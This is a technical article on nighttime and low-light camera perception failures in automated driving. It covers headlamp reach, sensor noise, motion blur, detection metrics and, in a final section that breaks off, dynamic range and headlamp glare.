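# Nighttime and Low-Light Perception Failures in Automated Driving

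## How a driving camera sees at night

Automated driving means a machine does some or all of the work of driving a car. Driver assistance, such as automatic emergency braking or lane keeping, works while a person remains in charge. Driverless systems need no such person within the areas and conditions their makers have chosen. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades these systems on six levels. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a survey of cameras for cars, places the driver inside the control loop at levels 2 and 3 and outside it at levels 4 and 5.

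All of these systems depend on perception, the software that turns sensor readings into an account of what surrounds the car. Much of this perception relies on cameras, because they are cheap and pick up colour, lettering and brake lights. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser pulses, but an ordinary camera is passive. It only samples the light that reaches it, and at night very little does. About half of traffic deaths occur in the dark or at dawn or dusk, according to Brumbelow's *Headlights*, a research page of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

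### From the lamp to the network

When a car's headlamp lights a pedestrian in a dark coat on a road without street lamps, the coat absorbs nearly all of the light. It scatters the rest in every direction, some of it back towards the car. The windscreen absorbs a little of this light and, if it is dirty or scratched, scatters a little more. The camera's lens collects the light that enters an opening a few millimetres wide and focuses it on the sensor, a grid of millions of pixels.

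Each pixel collects electric charge while light falls on it. The electronics then convert the charge to a voltage and the voltage to a number, according to Imatest, a maker of camera-testing equipment. In most colour cameras, a red, green or blue filter over each pixel blocks much of the light before it reaches the pixel. The exposure is also short, because a camera that delivers 30 frames a second cannot expose any of them for longer than a thirtieth of a second. It therefore cannot use the long exposures that photographers usually take on a tripod at night.

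The raw numbers go to the image signal processor (ISP), a chip or software that turns them into a viewable picture. It fills in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, corrects the colour balance, smooths away noise and compresses a very wide range of brightness, often to just 256 levels per colour. The neural network receives this picture, often shrunk to save computing time.

Later processing cannot recover light that an earlier step lost. A network trained on many similar scenes can predict well what a dark patch probably contains, but that prediction relies on its training and adds no evidence to the image.

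### How much light there is

Lux measures the light falling on a surface. Direct sun gives tens of thousands of lux, up to about 100,000, and a full moon gives a few tenths of a lux at most. In the United States, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (the eCFR is the government's online code of regulations) defines daylight for its braking tests as 2,000 lux or more and darkness as 0.2 lux or less, a ratio of 10,000 to one. The darkness figure excludes light from the car's own lamps, and the rule requires separate tests with low and high beams.

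A street with lamps is much closer to the dark end of that range than it looks to the human eye. *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025), from Europe's new-car safety programme, Euro NCAP, describes a night test set-up that simulates an urban main road. The light averages 16 to 22 lux along the car's path in most scenarios and exceeds 5 lux along the pedestrian's. With the lamps off, the background light must stay below 1 lux. *Night Crashes Are 19% Lower for Vehicles With IIHS Good-Rated Headlights*, a report in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, puts the light level at the end of twilight on a clear day at about 3 lux.

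On an unlit road the headlamps supply practically everything, and their light thins out fast. A lamp throws its light into a cone. At twice the distance the same light covers four times the area, so each patch gets a quarter as much. With the lamp's intensity $I$ in candela and the distance $d$ in metres, the light on a surface facing the lamp is

$$E = I/d^2 \text{ lux.}$$

*A Novel Way of Optimizing Headlight Distributions Based on Real Life Traffic* (Kobbert, Erkan and colleagues, 2023) used a low beam that peaked at 21,000 candela and a high beam that peaked at the US limit of 75,000. The last two rows of the table give the formula's results for those peaks.

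| Situation | Light on the surface (lux) |
|---|---|
| Direct sun | 32,000 to 100,000 |
| Daylight, US braking test | 2,000 or more |
| Sunset, clear sky | about 400 |
| Lit street, car's path, Euro NCAP test | 16 to 22 |
| End of twilight, clear sky | about 3 |
| Darkness without headlamps, US braking test | 0.2 or less |
| Low-beam peak at 25, 50 and 100 m | 34, 8.4 and 2.1 |
| High-beam peak at 25, 50 and 100 m | 120, 30 and 7.5 |

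For a camera, the loss with distance is steeper than these rows suggest. The light per pixel is proportional to the illumination, so a pedestrian at 100 m looks a quarter as bright as one at 50 m. She also covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects one sixteenth as much light from her in total, and the network has to find a fainter, smaller shape.

The low-beam row is also optimistic because the brightest part of a low beam points at the road. SAE's *Pedestrian Visibility* (2009), a document on low beams, describes the main purpose of forward lighting as "not to see the world but to see the road". To avoid dazzling oncoming drivers, a low beam has a cut-off, a fairly sharp upper edge above which the light is much dimmer, and the lamp tilts slightly downward. Kobbert and colleagues give the European tilt as 1%, or 1 cm of drop per metre. From a lamp 69 cm above the ground, the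 edge of such a beam meets the road at 69 m. At 40 m the edge is 29 cm high, so the beam lights a pedestrian's shins but leaves the chest dark.

Their experiments show how the cut-off limits a low beam's reach. On an unlit airstrip, volunteers drove at 50 km/h towards human-shaped dummies, painted matte black to reflect 5% of the light, and pressed a button when they saw one. With the full low beam, they spotted the dummies at 62.8 m on average. If only intensity mattered, reach would vary with its square root, and halving the lamp's output would have cut the average to about 44 m. It fell only to 52.6 m, a drop that was not statistically significant. High beams, which have no cut-off, followed the formula more closely. Increasing their intensity from 75,000 to 215,000 candela, the maximum under United Nations rules, raised the average from 107 m to 167 m, against a prediction of about 181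 m. A stronger low beam therefore adds little reach unless its cut-off is also raised.

### Reach against stopping distance

Whether a given reach suffices depends on speed. A car that travels at speed $v$ covers $vt$ before its brakes take hold, where $t$ is the delay, and then needs $v^2/2a$ to stop at a deceleration $a$. Suppose an automatic system needs half a second from the moment the pedestrian becomes detectable, and then brakes at 7 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road (the surface in the US test would allow roughly 10). From 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, it needs

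$$27.8 \times 0.5 + \frac{27.8^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 14 + 55 = 69 \text{ m.}$$

Brumbelow reports that the headlights of an ordinary car, a 2024 Subaru Solterra, reach an obstacle in the left lane at 202 feet (62 m) on low beams and 533 feet (162 m) on high beams. On low beams, the car would still be travelling at about 37 km/h when it reached the obstacle. The highest speed from which it could stop in time is around 94 km/h, or around 75 km/h with a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. High beams leave room to spare in both cases.

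The reach is the weak point in this calculation because it is not always measured the same way. IIHS's *Rationale and Supporting Work for Headlight Test and Rating Protocol* (2015) defines it as the distance at which the lamps still deliver 5 lux to a point 25 cm above the road. Researchers more often use 3 lux for low-contrast objects. IIHS chose 5 because instruments measure it more reliably in a moving car and because it should suffice even for obstacles with very little contrast. By this measure, the low beams IIHS has tested reach 125 to 460 feet (38 to 140 m), according to Automotive Fleet. IIHS reported that the average rose from under 180 feet to over 200 in the first years of the ratings.

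AAA's *Test Results* (2015), from the American motoring club, gives low beams a much longer range, 300 feet (91 m) for simple halogen lamps and 450 feet (137 m) for LEDs. Its safe speeds are still lower, at 39 and 52 mph (63 and 84 km/h), because it applies highway-design guidelines that assume slow reactions and gentle braking. When Kobbert and colleagues recalculated their low-beam result for a 95% chance of detection instead of 50%, the distance fell to 37 m. The automatic system in the calculation above could stop within that distance only from about 70 km/h or less.

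The shorter distances deserve more weight for a pedestrian in dark clothes because they come from dark, human-shaped targets rather than a light meter. But all of these distances are based on human eyesight. *Performance Limitations Analysis of Visual Sensors in Low Light Conditions* (Tong, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reports a proving-ground test in which the car's low beams improved the camera software's results when the object was less than 87.5 m away. This improvement does not mean the software can be relied on at that distance.

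### What the network returns, and how researchers score it

Research on night driving often uses two types of network, detectors and segmenters. A detector draws a box around each object in the image and gives it a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A segmenter assigns a class to every pixel, producing a map of road, pavement, sky, person and so on. Basic segmentation does not separate individuals, so two people standing close together appear as one region. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) describes these tasks and the usual scores.

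Scoring a predicted box begins with intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. Suppose both boxes are the same size and 40 pixels wide, but the prediction sits 10 pixels to the side. The overlap is 30 pixels wide and together they span 50, so the IoU is 0.6. The common threshold is 0.5, so this detection counts as correct. A distant pedestrian may be only 10 pixels wide, and a shift of just 4 pixels then lowers the IoU to 6/14, or 0.43, which counts as wrong. Small position errors therefore lower IoU most for distant pedestrians, who are also the dimmest.

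Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Suppose a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector returns 80 boxes, of which 72 are right. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.72 and its miss rate is 0.28. If the engineers also accept boxes of lower confidence, they might get 150 boxes, of which 85 are right. The miss rate improves to 0.15, but precision falls to 0.57, which in a car would mean more unnecessary braking.

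Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall as a number from 0 to 1, which many papers print as a percentage. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold drops. AP50 sets the required IoU at 50%, and stricter versions average the result over several IoU thresholds. When there are several classes, researchers average AP across them and often call the result mAP. Pedestrian benchmarks tend to report the miss rate instead, averaged over a range of false alarms per image, where lower is better.

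A car on the road runs its detector at one confidence threshold, chosen by its maker, while average precision (AP) summarizes performance across many thresholds. A fall in AP from 0.60 to 0.45 at night is therefore evidence that the detector is worse, but it can't be used alone to calculate how many pedestrians the car would miss.

The standard score for segmenters is mean IoU (mIoU), which computes the same ratio over pixels for each class and then averages across classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one. If a person fills 1% of an image's pixels and road fills the rest, a segmenter that labels everything as road gets 99% of the pixels right. Its IoU is 0.99 for road and 0 for person, so its mIoU is about 0.5.

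### Three ways to miss one pedestrian

A pedestrian in a dark coat is at the edge of the lane 40 m ahead, and an oncoming car appears close beside her in the image. The detector returns no box for her. This can happen in three different ways, and all three can occur in one frame.

The sensor may never have recorded the information needed to detect the pedestrian. Her coat is above the headlights' cut-off, so it receives only stray light, and it reflects perhaps a twentieth of that. The coat and the dark hedge behind her produce charges in the pixels that differ by less than the sensor's random error, so the coat has no outline in the data. Overexposure can also hide her. Where the oncoming lamp fills the pixels to their limit, they all hold the maximum value, and any part of her that falls among them is not recorded.

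Glare from oncoming headlamps can make a camera record misleading data. The light scatters in the windscreen and lens, and some of it lands on the pixels that should show a pedestrian's head and shoulders. Those pixels hold strong, steady values, but the light they record comes mostly from the headlamps. The network can then process that part of the image as glare with nobody there.

The pedestrian's shins are below the headlight cut-off, in about 13 lux, and may well be sharp in the frame. A person who studied the frame would recognize the two pale strips as legs and look for the rest of her. A detector trained mostly on images of whole figures in daylight has not learned to use this information. It may give the strips a confidence of 0.2, and the car's software would then discard them.

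Better training can recover her from evidence already in the frame only in this last case. The car needs more light, a more sensitive camera or a different type of sensor to deal with the coat, and cleaner optics or a view unaffected by the lamps to deal with the glow. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) instead sorts the causes of perception failures by whether they originate in the sensing vehicle, the environment or the target. This is useful for finding hazards, but the oncoming lamp would count as "environment" whether its light had erased her from the image or only made her harder to see.

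The three cases look identical from the output alone, so published failure rates seldom distinguish between them. Comparing networks helps a little. Tong and colleagues ran two well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, in the same controlled scenes. Low light, distance and oncoming high beams could each cause failures, which fits any of the three explanations. But Faster R-CNN did better in most scenarios, and if one network finds an object that another misses in the same image, the lighting cannot be the only cause of the miss.

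If every network fails to detect a pedestrian in a stored image, the sensor may still have recorded her. The image signal processor (ISP) may have reduced the contrast between her and the background when it compressed the brightness range. Only the raw sensor data could show whether the sensor recorded her.

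## Low light, noise and motion blur

A dark coat becomes indistinguishable from a hedge in a camera image when the difference between their pixel values is smaller than the random error, or noise, in those values. This noise follows from the physics of light and a few properties of the sensor, so engineers can estimate in advance how little light a camera can work in. Exposing each frame for longer reduces the noise but blurs the image when the car is moving, so the exposure time of a night camera is a compromise between noise and blur.

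### Where the noise comes from

A photon that reaches a pixel may free one electron in the silicon, and the pixel's reading is in effect a count of these electrons. Even under perfectly steady light, the count varies from frame to frame because photons arrive at random moments. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average has a typical random error of $\sqrt{N}$. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes this error, called shot noise, as a fundamental limit that even a perfect sensor cannot avoid. The error is 100 electrons, or 1% of the signal, for a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons, but 4 electrons, or 25%, for a pixel that collects 16.

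Heat also frees electrons in the pixel, which add to those freed by light. The camera can subtract the average number of these dark-current electrons, $D$, but their shot noise, $\sqrt{D}$, remains. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes dark noise as proportional to exposure time and doubling with every 8 °C of warming. Driving cameras use such short exposures that dark noise usually matters little. *JOCA* (Yan, Bryson and Dansereau, 2025), a study of camera design for driving, omits it from its simulation for that reason, though it also assumes room temperature.

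Read noise comes from the electronics that turn the charge into a voltage and then a number. It adds an error of $r$ electrons, typically a few, to every reading, however bright or dark the scene. Independent errors combine by adding their variances, so the total variance is $N + D + r^2$ and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of one pixel is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + D + r^2}}.$$

In bright light $N$ is much larger than the other two terms and the SNR is close to $\sqrt{N}$, which *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) gives as the maximum for an ideal camera. Halving the light then lowers the SNR by only 29%. In very dim light $r^2$ dominates, the SNR is close to $N/r$, and halving the light halves the SNR. With a read noise of 3 electrons, the transition between these regimes is at around 9 electrons per pixel. Gilroy, O'Dwyer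 and Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, warn that noise can become the dominant factor in a night image.

### A coat against a hedge

A high SNR does not make an object visible. A blank white wall in sunshine has an excellent SNR and nothing to detect. A detector needs a difference between the object and whatever lies behind it. Take one pixel on the pedestrian's coat, with $N_p$ electrons, and one on the background, with $N_b$. Each has its own shot noise and read noise, and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two variances. If dark current is negligible, the contrast version of the SNR is

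$$\frac{|N_p - N_b|}{\sqrt{N_p + N_b + 2r^2}}.$$

The automotive image-quality standard IEEE P2020 uses a contrast-to-noise ratio to determine the range of brightness that a camera can capture, according to Image Engineering, a maker of camera-testing equipment.

Suppose the read noise is 3 electrons. By day the coat pixel collects 14,000 electrons and the hedge pixel 20,000. The difference is 6,000, about 32 times its random error of about 184. At night each pixel collects a thousandth as much, 14 electrons for the coat and 20 for the hedge. The coat is still 30% darker than the hedge, but the difference is now 6 electrons, only about 0.8 times its random error of 7.2. The coat pixel will come out brighter than the hedge pixel in roughly one frame out of five.

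Nearby pedestrians can still be detected in a noisy image because they cover many pixels. Adding up $n$ pixels multiplies the brightness difference between pedestrian and background by $n$ but the random error only by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of difference to error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Pedestrians farther away are harder to detect because they are both smaller and dimmer in the image.

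The table applies this to a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.75 m tall, with the hedge just behind her. It assumes a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which roughly corresponds to an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 51° field of view. It also assumes that only the headlamps light the scene and that their light weakens with the square of the distance. The figures of 14 and 20 electrons are for a distance of 30 m.

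| Distance | Electrons per pixel, coat and hedge | Contrast SNR of one pixel | Pixels on the pedestrian | Contrast SNR of the whole figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 14 and 20 | 0.83 | 3,900 | 52 |
| 60 m | 3.5 and 5 | 0.29 | 970 | 9.1 |
| 100 m | 1.3 and 1.8 | 0.12 | 350 | 2.2 |

The Rose criterion, a common rule of thumb, holds that an observer needs a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 to pick out a shape reliably. By that rule, the pedestrian is easy to detect at 30 m but can't be reliably detected at 100 m. In the daylight case, the ratio at 100 m would be about 600, because the sun lights near and far objects equally.

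At 60 m, the pedestrian's whole figure passes the test comfortably, but her head covers only about 55 pixels and scores 2.2. The data contain a dark upright patch without the detail needed to distinguish a person from a post or a gap in the hedge.

Lowering the sensor's read noise helps most at long range. Eliminating it would raise the ratio at 30 m only from 52 to 64, because shot noise accounts for most of the error there. At 100 m, the ratio would rise from 2.2 to 5.8, just above the threshold.

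These best-case figures assume an evenly dark coat, an evenly lit hedge and a detector that adds up exactly the right pixels. They also assume that errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, which is not true of real sensors. *ELVIS* (2025), a paper on finding objects in dark video, includes banding in its noise model. Banding consists of horizontal or vertical lines that are characteristic of the camera and prominent at high amplification. All the pixels in a band share the same error, so adding them up does not reduce it.

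### What gain, rounding and denoising do

In the dark a camera raises its gain, which means that it amplifies the signal before storing it. Photographers know this as the ISO setting. A gain of $G$ multiplies the signal and the noise alike, and cancels out:

$$\frac{GN}{\sqrt{G^2 (N + D + r^2)}} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + D + r^2}}.$$

Raising the gain brightens the image but also amplifies its noise. A pixel that collected 14 electrons still provides only 14 electrons' worth of information. The same holds in the noise model of Yan and colleagues. Their exposure controller keeps the gain as low as it can, because at a given final brightness, a lower gain means the pixel has gathered more light.

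The one real use of gain is to protect a weak signal from rounding. The camera converts a continuous voltage into one of a fixed number of levels. If 25,000 electrons correspond to the top of an 8-bit scale with 256 evenly spaced levels, each step is about 98 electrons, and signals of 14 and 20 electrons both round to 0. Averaging cannot recover the pedestrian, because every pixel on her and on the hedge is 0. If the camera first applies a gain of 16, each step is about 6 electrons, and the two signals become 2 and 3. A 12-bit reading without gain has steps of about the same size and also keeps the signals distinct.

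Most cameras read the sensor at a higher bit depth and convert the picture to 8 bits at the end. The ISP applies a tone curve that gives dark tones more of the 256 levels than even spacing would, and with the standard curve for computer displays the coat and the hedge come out one level apart. The human eye ignores a difference that small, but a network can use it if no step in between removes it. In the simulated camera of *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022), rounding error enters before the colour correction and the tone curve, so those steps magnify it along with the signal. *ELVIS* describes the visible result as grainy or blocky patches, most noticeable at low bit depth.

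Denoising is the other large change the ISP makes to the image. The simplest method replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbours. Averaging over 5 by 5 pixels cuts independent noise to a fifth, which raises the coat's contrast SNR from 0.8 to about 4 inside large areas. It also blurs anything narrower than 5 pixels. A shin 10 cm wide at 60 m covers about 3 pixels, so the filter mixes it with the road on either side. More elaborate filters are designed to average only along edges or within similar regions, but at an SNR below 1 they often cannot distinguish a faint edge from a chance run of bright pixels. Some filters also average over successive frames, which works for a parked car but leaves trails behind moving objects.

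Denoising adds no evidence, but it can make the existing evidence easier for a network to use, because most networks learned from clean, bright images. Imandi, Chethana and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaFuse-Det* that enhancement amplifies noise as well as signal. But when they removed contrast enhancement from their detector, which combines an ordinary camera with a second type of sensor, its F1 score (a single measure of precision and recall) fell from 59% to 55%. Lin and colleagues note that manufacturers generally tune ISPs for human viewers, and that it is uncertain whether this tuning also suits networks.

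### Exposure and motion blur

To improve the SNR at its source, the camera has to collect more electrons. A wider lens aperture or larger pixels would help, but neither can change after the camera is built. Exposure time is the only large adjustment available while the car is driving. At 30 frames a second it cannot exceed 33 ms, and night cameras work close to that limit. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset filmed with an action camera behind a windscreen, lists 1/40 of a second (25 ms) at ISO 1600 as a representative night setting.

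During an exposure of $t$ seconds, an object that moves sideways at speed $v$ covers $vt$ metres. At a distance $d$, a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels shows each metre as $f/d$ pixels. The smear in pixels is therefore

$$b = \frac{f v t}{d}.$$

With the 2,000-pixel camera and a 30 ms exposure, a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, 30 m away, blurs by 3 pixels. She is 33 pixels wide, so the blur does little more than soften her outline. For a car crossing the road at 50 km/h, 100 m away, Lin and colleagues calculate a larger blur of 9.8 pixels, with the same exposure and a somewhat sharper camera.

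The camera's own rotation causes the largest smears. A car turning at 20° a second, as at a junction, rotates its camera by 0.6° during a 30 ms exposure. This smears the image by about 21 pixels, for near and far objects alike. The pedestrian at 30 m loses much of her shape. At 100 m she is only 10 pixels wide, so the smear is about twice her width.

Driving straight ahead blurs the image less, and unevenly. Objects near the point the car is heading for hardly move in the image, while those to the side move outwards faster as the car approaches. At 100 km/h, the image of a person standing 2 m to the side of the car's path smears by about 0.9 pixels at 60 m and 3.7 pixels at 30 m. A street sign can therefore be easier to read from farther away, according to Gabriel Bowers, an engineer at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras, in an interview with AutoSens, an organiser of vehicle-sensor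 conferences. At 120 km/h and an exposure of 11 ms, the sign's image smears by about 3 micrometres on the sensor at 50 m and 7 micrometres at 30 m, so the smear grows faster than the image of the sign. Bowers said vibration also causes blur. The images in DarkDriving, a night driving dataset, were recorded at low speed to avoid motion blur, but a car in traffic cannot always drive slowly.

The next table shows the trade-off for the pedestrian at 30 m.

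| Exposure | Electrons, coat and hedge | Contrast SNR of one pixel | Smear, pedestrian crossing | Smear, car turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 ms | 3.5 and 5 | 0.29 | 0.75 px | 5 px |
| 15 ms | 7 and 10 | 0.51 | 1.5 px | 10 px |
| 30 ms | 14 and 20 | 0.83 | 3 px | 21 px |

Quadrupling the exposure time quadruples the motion blur and, here, increases the SNR by a factor of 2.9. That factor lies between two and four. It approaches two when shot noise dominates, because the SNR then grows with the square root of the light, and four when read noise dominates. Longer exposures therefore improve SNR most in the darkest parts of the scene.

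Longer exposures stop helping once the smear is wider than the object. In the turning car, the image moves across the sensor at about 700 pixels a second, so the pedestrian at 100 m, who is 10 pixels wide, crosses any given pixel in 14 ms. If the exposure lasts longer than that, the pixel collects no more light from her, only light from the hedge, which adds shot noise.

One way to limit motion blur is to keep exposures short and remove the resulting noise in software. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review, recommends this for fast-moving vehicles but warns that brightening the short exposure is not enough. It recommends removing noise and correcting exposure together, preferably on the raw sensor data. Very short exposures can also miss the pulses of LED lamps.

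A more radical option is to choose the exposure after recording. *Quanta Perception as Probabilistic Events* (2026) uses a sensor that registers individual photons in a rapid series of frames, including frames from a drive at night. Software then adds up frames separately for each pixel, many where the scene is still and few where it moves, so the whole picture doesn't have to share one compromise between noise and motion blur. Pixels where the scene is both dark and fast-moving still require that compromise, and some movements were too quick even for the shortest exposure.

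### Controlled experiments

A detector can fail because of the camera's settings even when the scene is bright enough. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) tested four detection algorithms at 50, 400 and 3,200 lux with many combinations of shutter speed and gain. At each light level, every algorithm worked with only some of the combinations, and the best combination differed between algorithms. The four algorithms are now old, and 50 lux is brighter than most lit streets. The result still matters when comparing detectors at night, because a ranking made at one camera setting may not hold at another.

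Lin and colleagues measured the range of workable exposures. They simulated movement, shot noise, dark noise and rounding on a picture of a stop sign at three sizes, then ran a standard detector, YOLOv5m, on the results. The detector needed an exposure of at least 1 ms to find a sign 100 pixels wide, and at least 5 ms to find one 32 pixels wide. This roughly matches the averaging argument. The small sign has a tenth of the pixels, so each pixel needs about three times the SNR, which takes between three and ten times the exposure.

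Movement shortened the longest exposure at which the signs could be detected. With little or no blur, the small sign stayed detectable up to about 75 ms, when overexposure began to erase it. When it moved at 200 pixels a second, as it would in the 2,000-pixel camera's image in a gentle bend, the limit dropped to 20 ms. The smear was then 4 pixels, an eighth of the sign's width. The limit for the largest sign fell only from 84 to 78 ms. Fine detail was lost at shorter exposures than the overall shape. At the same speed, the middle-sized sign, 50 pixels wide, was detectable up to 70 ms, but a text-reading program could read the word STOP only up to 32 ms.

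The standard SNR of a test image predicted almost none of this, because a smeared image can have very little noise. Bowers criticizes the industry's camera validation for the same reason and recommends noise-equivalent quanta, which amounts to a separate SNR for coarse and fine detail. Lin and colleagues found that this measure tracked detection performance better than standard SNR when they varied the exposure, but all the measures they plotted did poorly when they varied the amount of blur. A good laboratory score is therefore weak evidence that a camera's images will work for a detector in a moving vehicle.

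Yan and colleagues varied noise and blur separately in simulated driving scenes. A small network set the exposure and gain for each frame, and they trained a detector on the resulting images. They used mean average precision (mAP) to compare two existing cameras, from FLIR and Basler, with a camera whose hardware the software had optimised for each condition.

| Condition | FLIR, 1.55 µm pixels | Basler, 3.75 µm pixels | Optimised camera |
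|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic noise and blur | 0.318 | 0.289 | 0.325 |
| Noise × 10 | 0.263 | 0.286 | 0.296 |
| Noise × 20 | 0.234 | 0.276 | 0.289 |
| Blur × 2 | 0.297 | 0.259 | 0.300 |
| Blur × 4 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.303 |

The FLIR camera scored higher than the Basler under realistic conditions, but it lost 26% of its score at the highest noise level, while the Basler lost under 5%. The Basler's pixels have almost six times the area of the FLIR's and collect correspondingly more light. The two cameras also differ in sensor size and resolution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pixel size. The optimiser also selected larger pixels when conditions got worse, going from 2.4 µm under realistic conditions to 6.6 µm with motion blur, presumably because a pixel that gathers light faster needs a shorter exposure.

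Night photographs often have more than one fault. For *NightIQA*, Tian, Yi and colleagues (2026) took 1,769 photographs at night and found two or three distortions, such as noise, underexposure and blur, in 60% of them. They deliberately caused many of these faults, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often the faults occur in driving cameras. Still, the faults readily occur together, so experiments that increase noise and blur one at a time may understate their combined effect.

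In their proving-ground test, Tong and colleagues used real cameras in darkness and scored missed objects, wrong classes and badly placed bounding boxes in typical night-time city scenes. They varied the lighting, the distance and the object's sideways movement, and the sideways movement was also enough to cause failures. The blur formula predicts this, but an object crossing the road also passes in and out of the headlamp beam, which could cause the same failures.

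Faster R-CNN, which does better than YOLOv5 in most of these scenes, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each of them. YOLOv5 does both in one pass. Lin and colleagues note that the two-stage approach places its boxes more accurately and the one-stage approach is faster. A car with a slower detector travels farther before it brakes.

Another test with real sensors, *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), found that YOLOv5's confidence in a vehicle was far lower at night than by day and that it often missed the vehicle. Nearly half of the training data came from night scenes, so a lack of night examples does not obviously explain the result. The night frames were also the blurriest, possibly because the camera had automatically lengthened its exposure.

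A recent counterpart to the proving-ground test separates these causes better. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, Feng and Zhou (2026) trained a newer detector, YOLOv8x, on recordings, most of them dark, from a car driven in cities, in tunnels and on highways. They then repeatedly halved the light in six of the brighter test sequences, keeping the scenes and objects the same. At each step, they recalculated the photon counts with shot noise and a read noise of 5 electrons, let the simulated camera amplify the signal by up to 16 times, and rounded the result to 8 bits.

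The detector kept 87% of its AP at 1/8 of the light, 36% at 1/64, and 18% at 1/128. The steep part of the decline begins after the gain reaches its limit at 1/16 of the light. Below that level, the images get darker as well as noisier, so part of the loss probably comes from rounding and from the detector's difficulty with very dark images. More gain might have reduced the loss, even though it would not have captured more light.

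The simulation was also harsher than reality. The real night frames were about a hundred times darker than the well-lit ones, yet the detector's AP on them was 54% of its well-lit value. Feng and Zhou suggest this is because the real camera could lengthen its exposure further than the simulated one, and because night scenes contain lamps and headlights. The direction of the effect is reliable, but the exact percentages apply only to this simulated camera.

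In the recordings, a person's size in the image affected detection more than brightness or speed did, which is consistent with the averaging argument. In low light, the detector found 38% of all people but only 3% of those who covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. With the 2,000-pixel camera, the pedestrian in the first table would fall below that size at just under 60 m.

In low light, the detector using an ordinary camera found 43% of medium-sized objects that barely moved in the image and 19% of those that moved more than 20 pixels per frame. An event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel and has no fixed exposure, viewed the same scenes through the same kind of lens. The detector using its data found 66% of the slow objects and 60% of the fast ones. Since speed made much less difference with the event camera, blur is the most likely reason the ordinary camera's detector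 missed so many fast objects. Long night exposures may not be the only cause, because the event camera's lead also grew with speed in well-lit scenes, from 6 to 28 percentage points, though the fastest group there contained only 114 objects.

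## Headlight glare and the limits of dynamic range

A longer exposure collects more light from a pedestrian's dark coat, but it also collects more from an oncoming headlamp, and a pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons. A pixel that has reached this limit, its full-well capacity, is saturated and gives the same maximum value however much more light arrives. At the other end of the scale, read noise, the few electrons of error in every reading, swamps any smaller signal. Dynamic range is the ratio between the two limits, usually expressed in decibels (dB):

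$$\text{DR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\text{full-well capacity}}{\text{read noise}}.$$

Every factor of ten in dynamic range adds 20 dB. A pixel that can hold 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 2 electrons covers a range of 5,000 to 1, or 74 dB. A scene whose brightest part is a million times brighter than its darkest needs 120 dB.

In an ordinary encounter on a dark road, the luminance of an oncoming headlamp can be a million times that of a pedestrian's coat. Luminance, in candela per square metre (cd/m²), describes how bright a surface looks from a given direction. A low beam that sends 250 candela towards the camera from a lamp face of 50 cm² has a luminance of 50,000 cd/m². A coat that reflects 5% of the light and stands in about 3 lux has a luminance of 0.05 cd/m², which makes the ratio a million to one, or 120 dB. A high beam of 75,000 candela, aimed straight at the camera, would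 add another 50 dB.

Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, put the dynamic range of a typical outdoor scene at about 120 dB and that of the hardest scenes, such as a tunnel exit, at up to 180 dB. Conventional sensors cover 60 to 70 dB, and the high-dynamic-range (HDR) sensors in cars and robots cover around 120 to 140 dB.

Changing the exposure time shifts a sensor's range without widening it. If the coat yields 14 electrons, as in the earlier example, a lamp a million times brighter would yield 14 million, 1,400 times what the pixel can hold. With an exposure short enough to keep the lamp in range, the coat would yield a hundredth of an electron. A car must detect the colour of a traffic light and the outline of a cyclist next to the lamp, but it doesn't need detail inside the headlamp itself.

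### Three ways to extend the range

A sensor can merge a long exposure for the dark parts of the scene with a short one for the bright parts. With the 74 dB pixel, a second exposure 200 times shorter extends the range to a million to one. However, the SNR drops at the brightness where the long exposure saturates and the short one takes over. It falls from about 100, with nearly 10,000 electrons collected in the long exposure, to about 7, with only 50 collected in the short one. A third exposure of intermediate length would raise the lowest SNR where exposures meet to about 26, but it would add another picture taken at a different moment.

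Merging exposures taken at different times produces ghosts, which *Learnable Exposure Fusion for Dynamic Scenes* (2018) describes as several copies of the same object. If a very short exposure follows a 30 ms one, their midpoints are about 15 ms apart. In the turning car from the previous section, that misaligns the two images by 10 pixels, the full width of a pedestrian 100 m away.

Software can try to realign the pictures, but *UltraFusion* (2025) puts the usual limit for merging at an exposure difference of 3 to 4 stops, a factor of 8 to 16. Its own method handles 9 stops, a factor of 512, by using a generative image model to fill in the overexposed parts. Because the darker picture only guides the model, the model can add natural-looking detail that neither exposure recorded. This may be acceptable in a photograph, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether someone is standing beside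 a headlamp.

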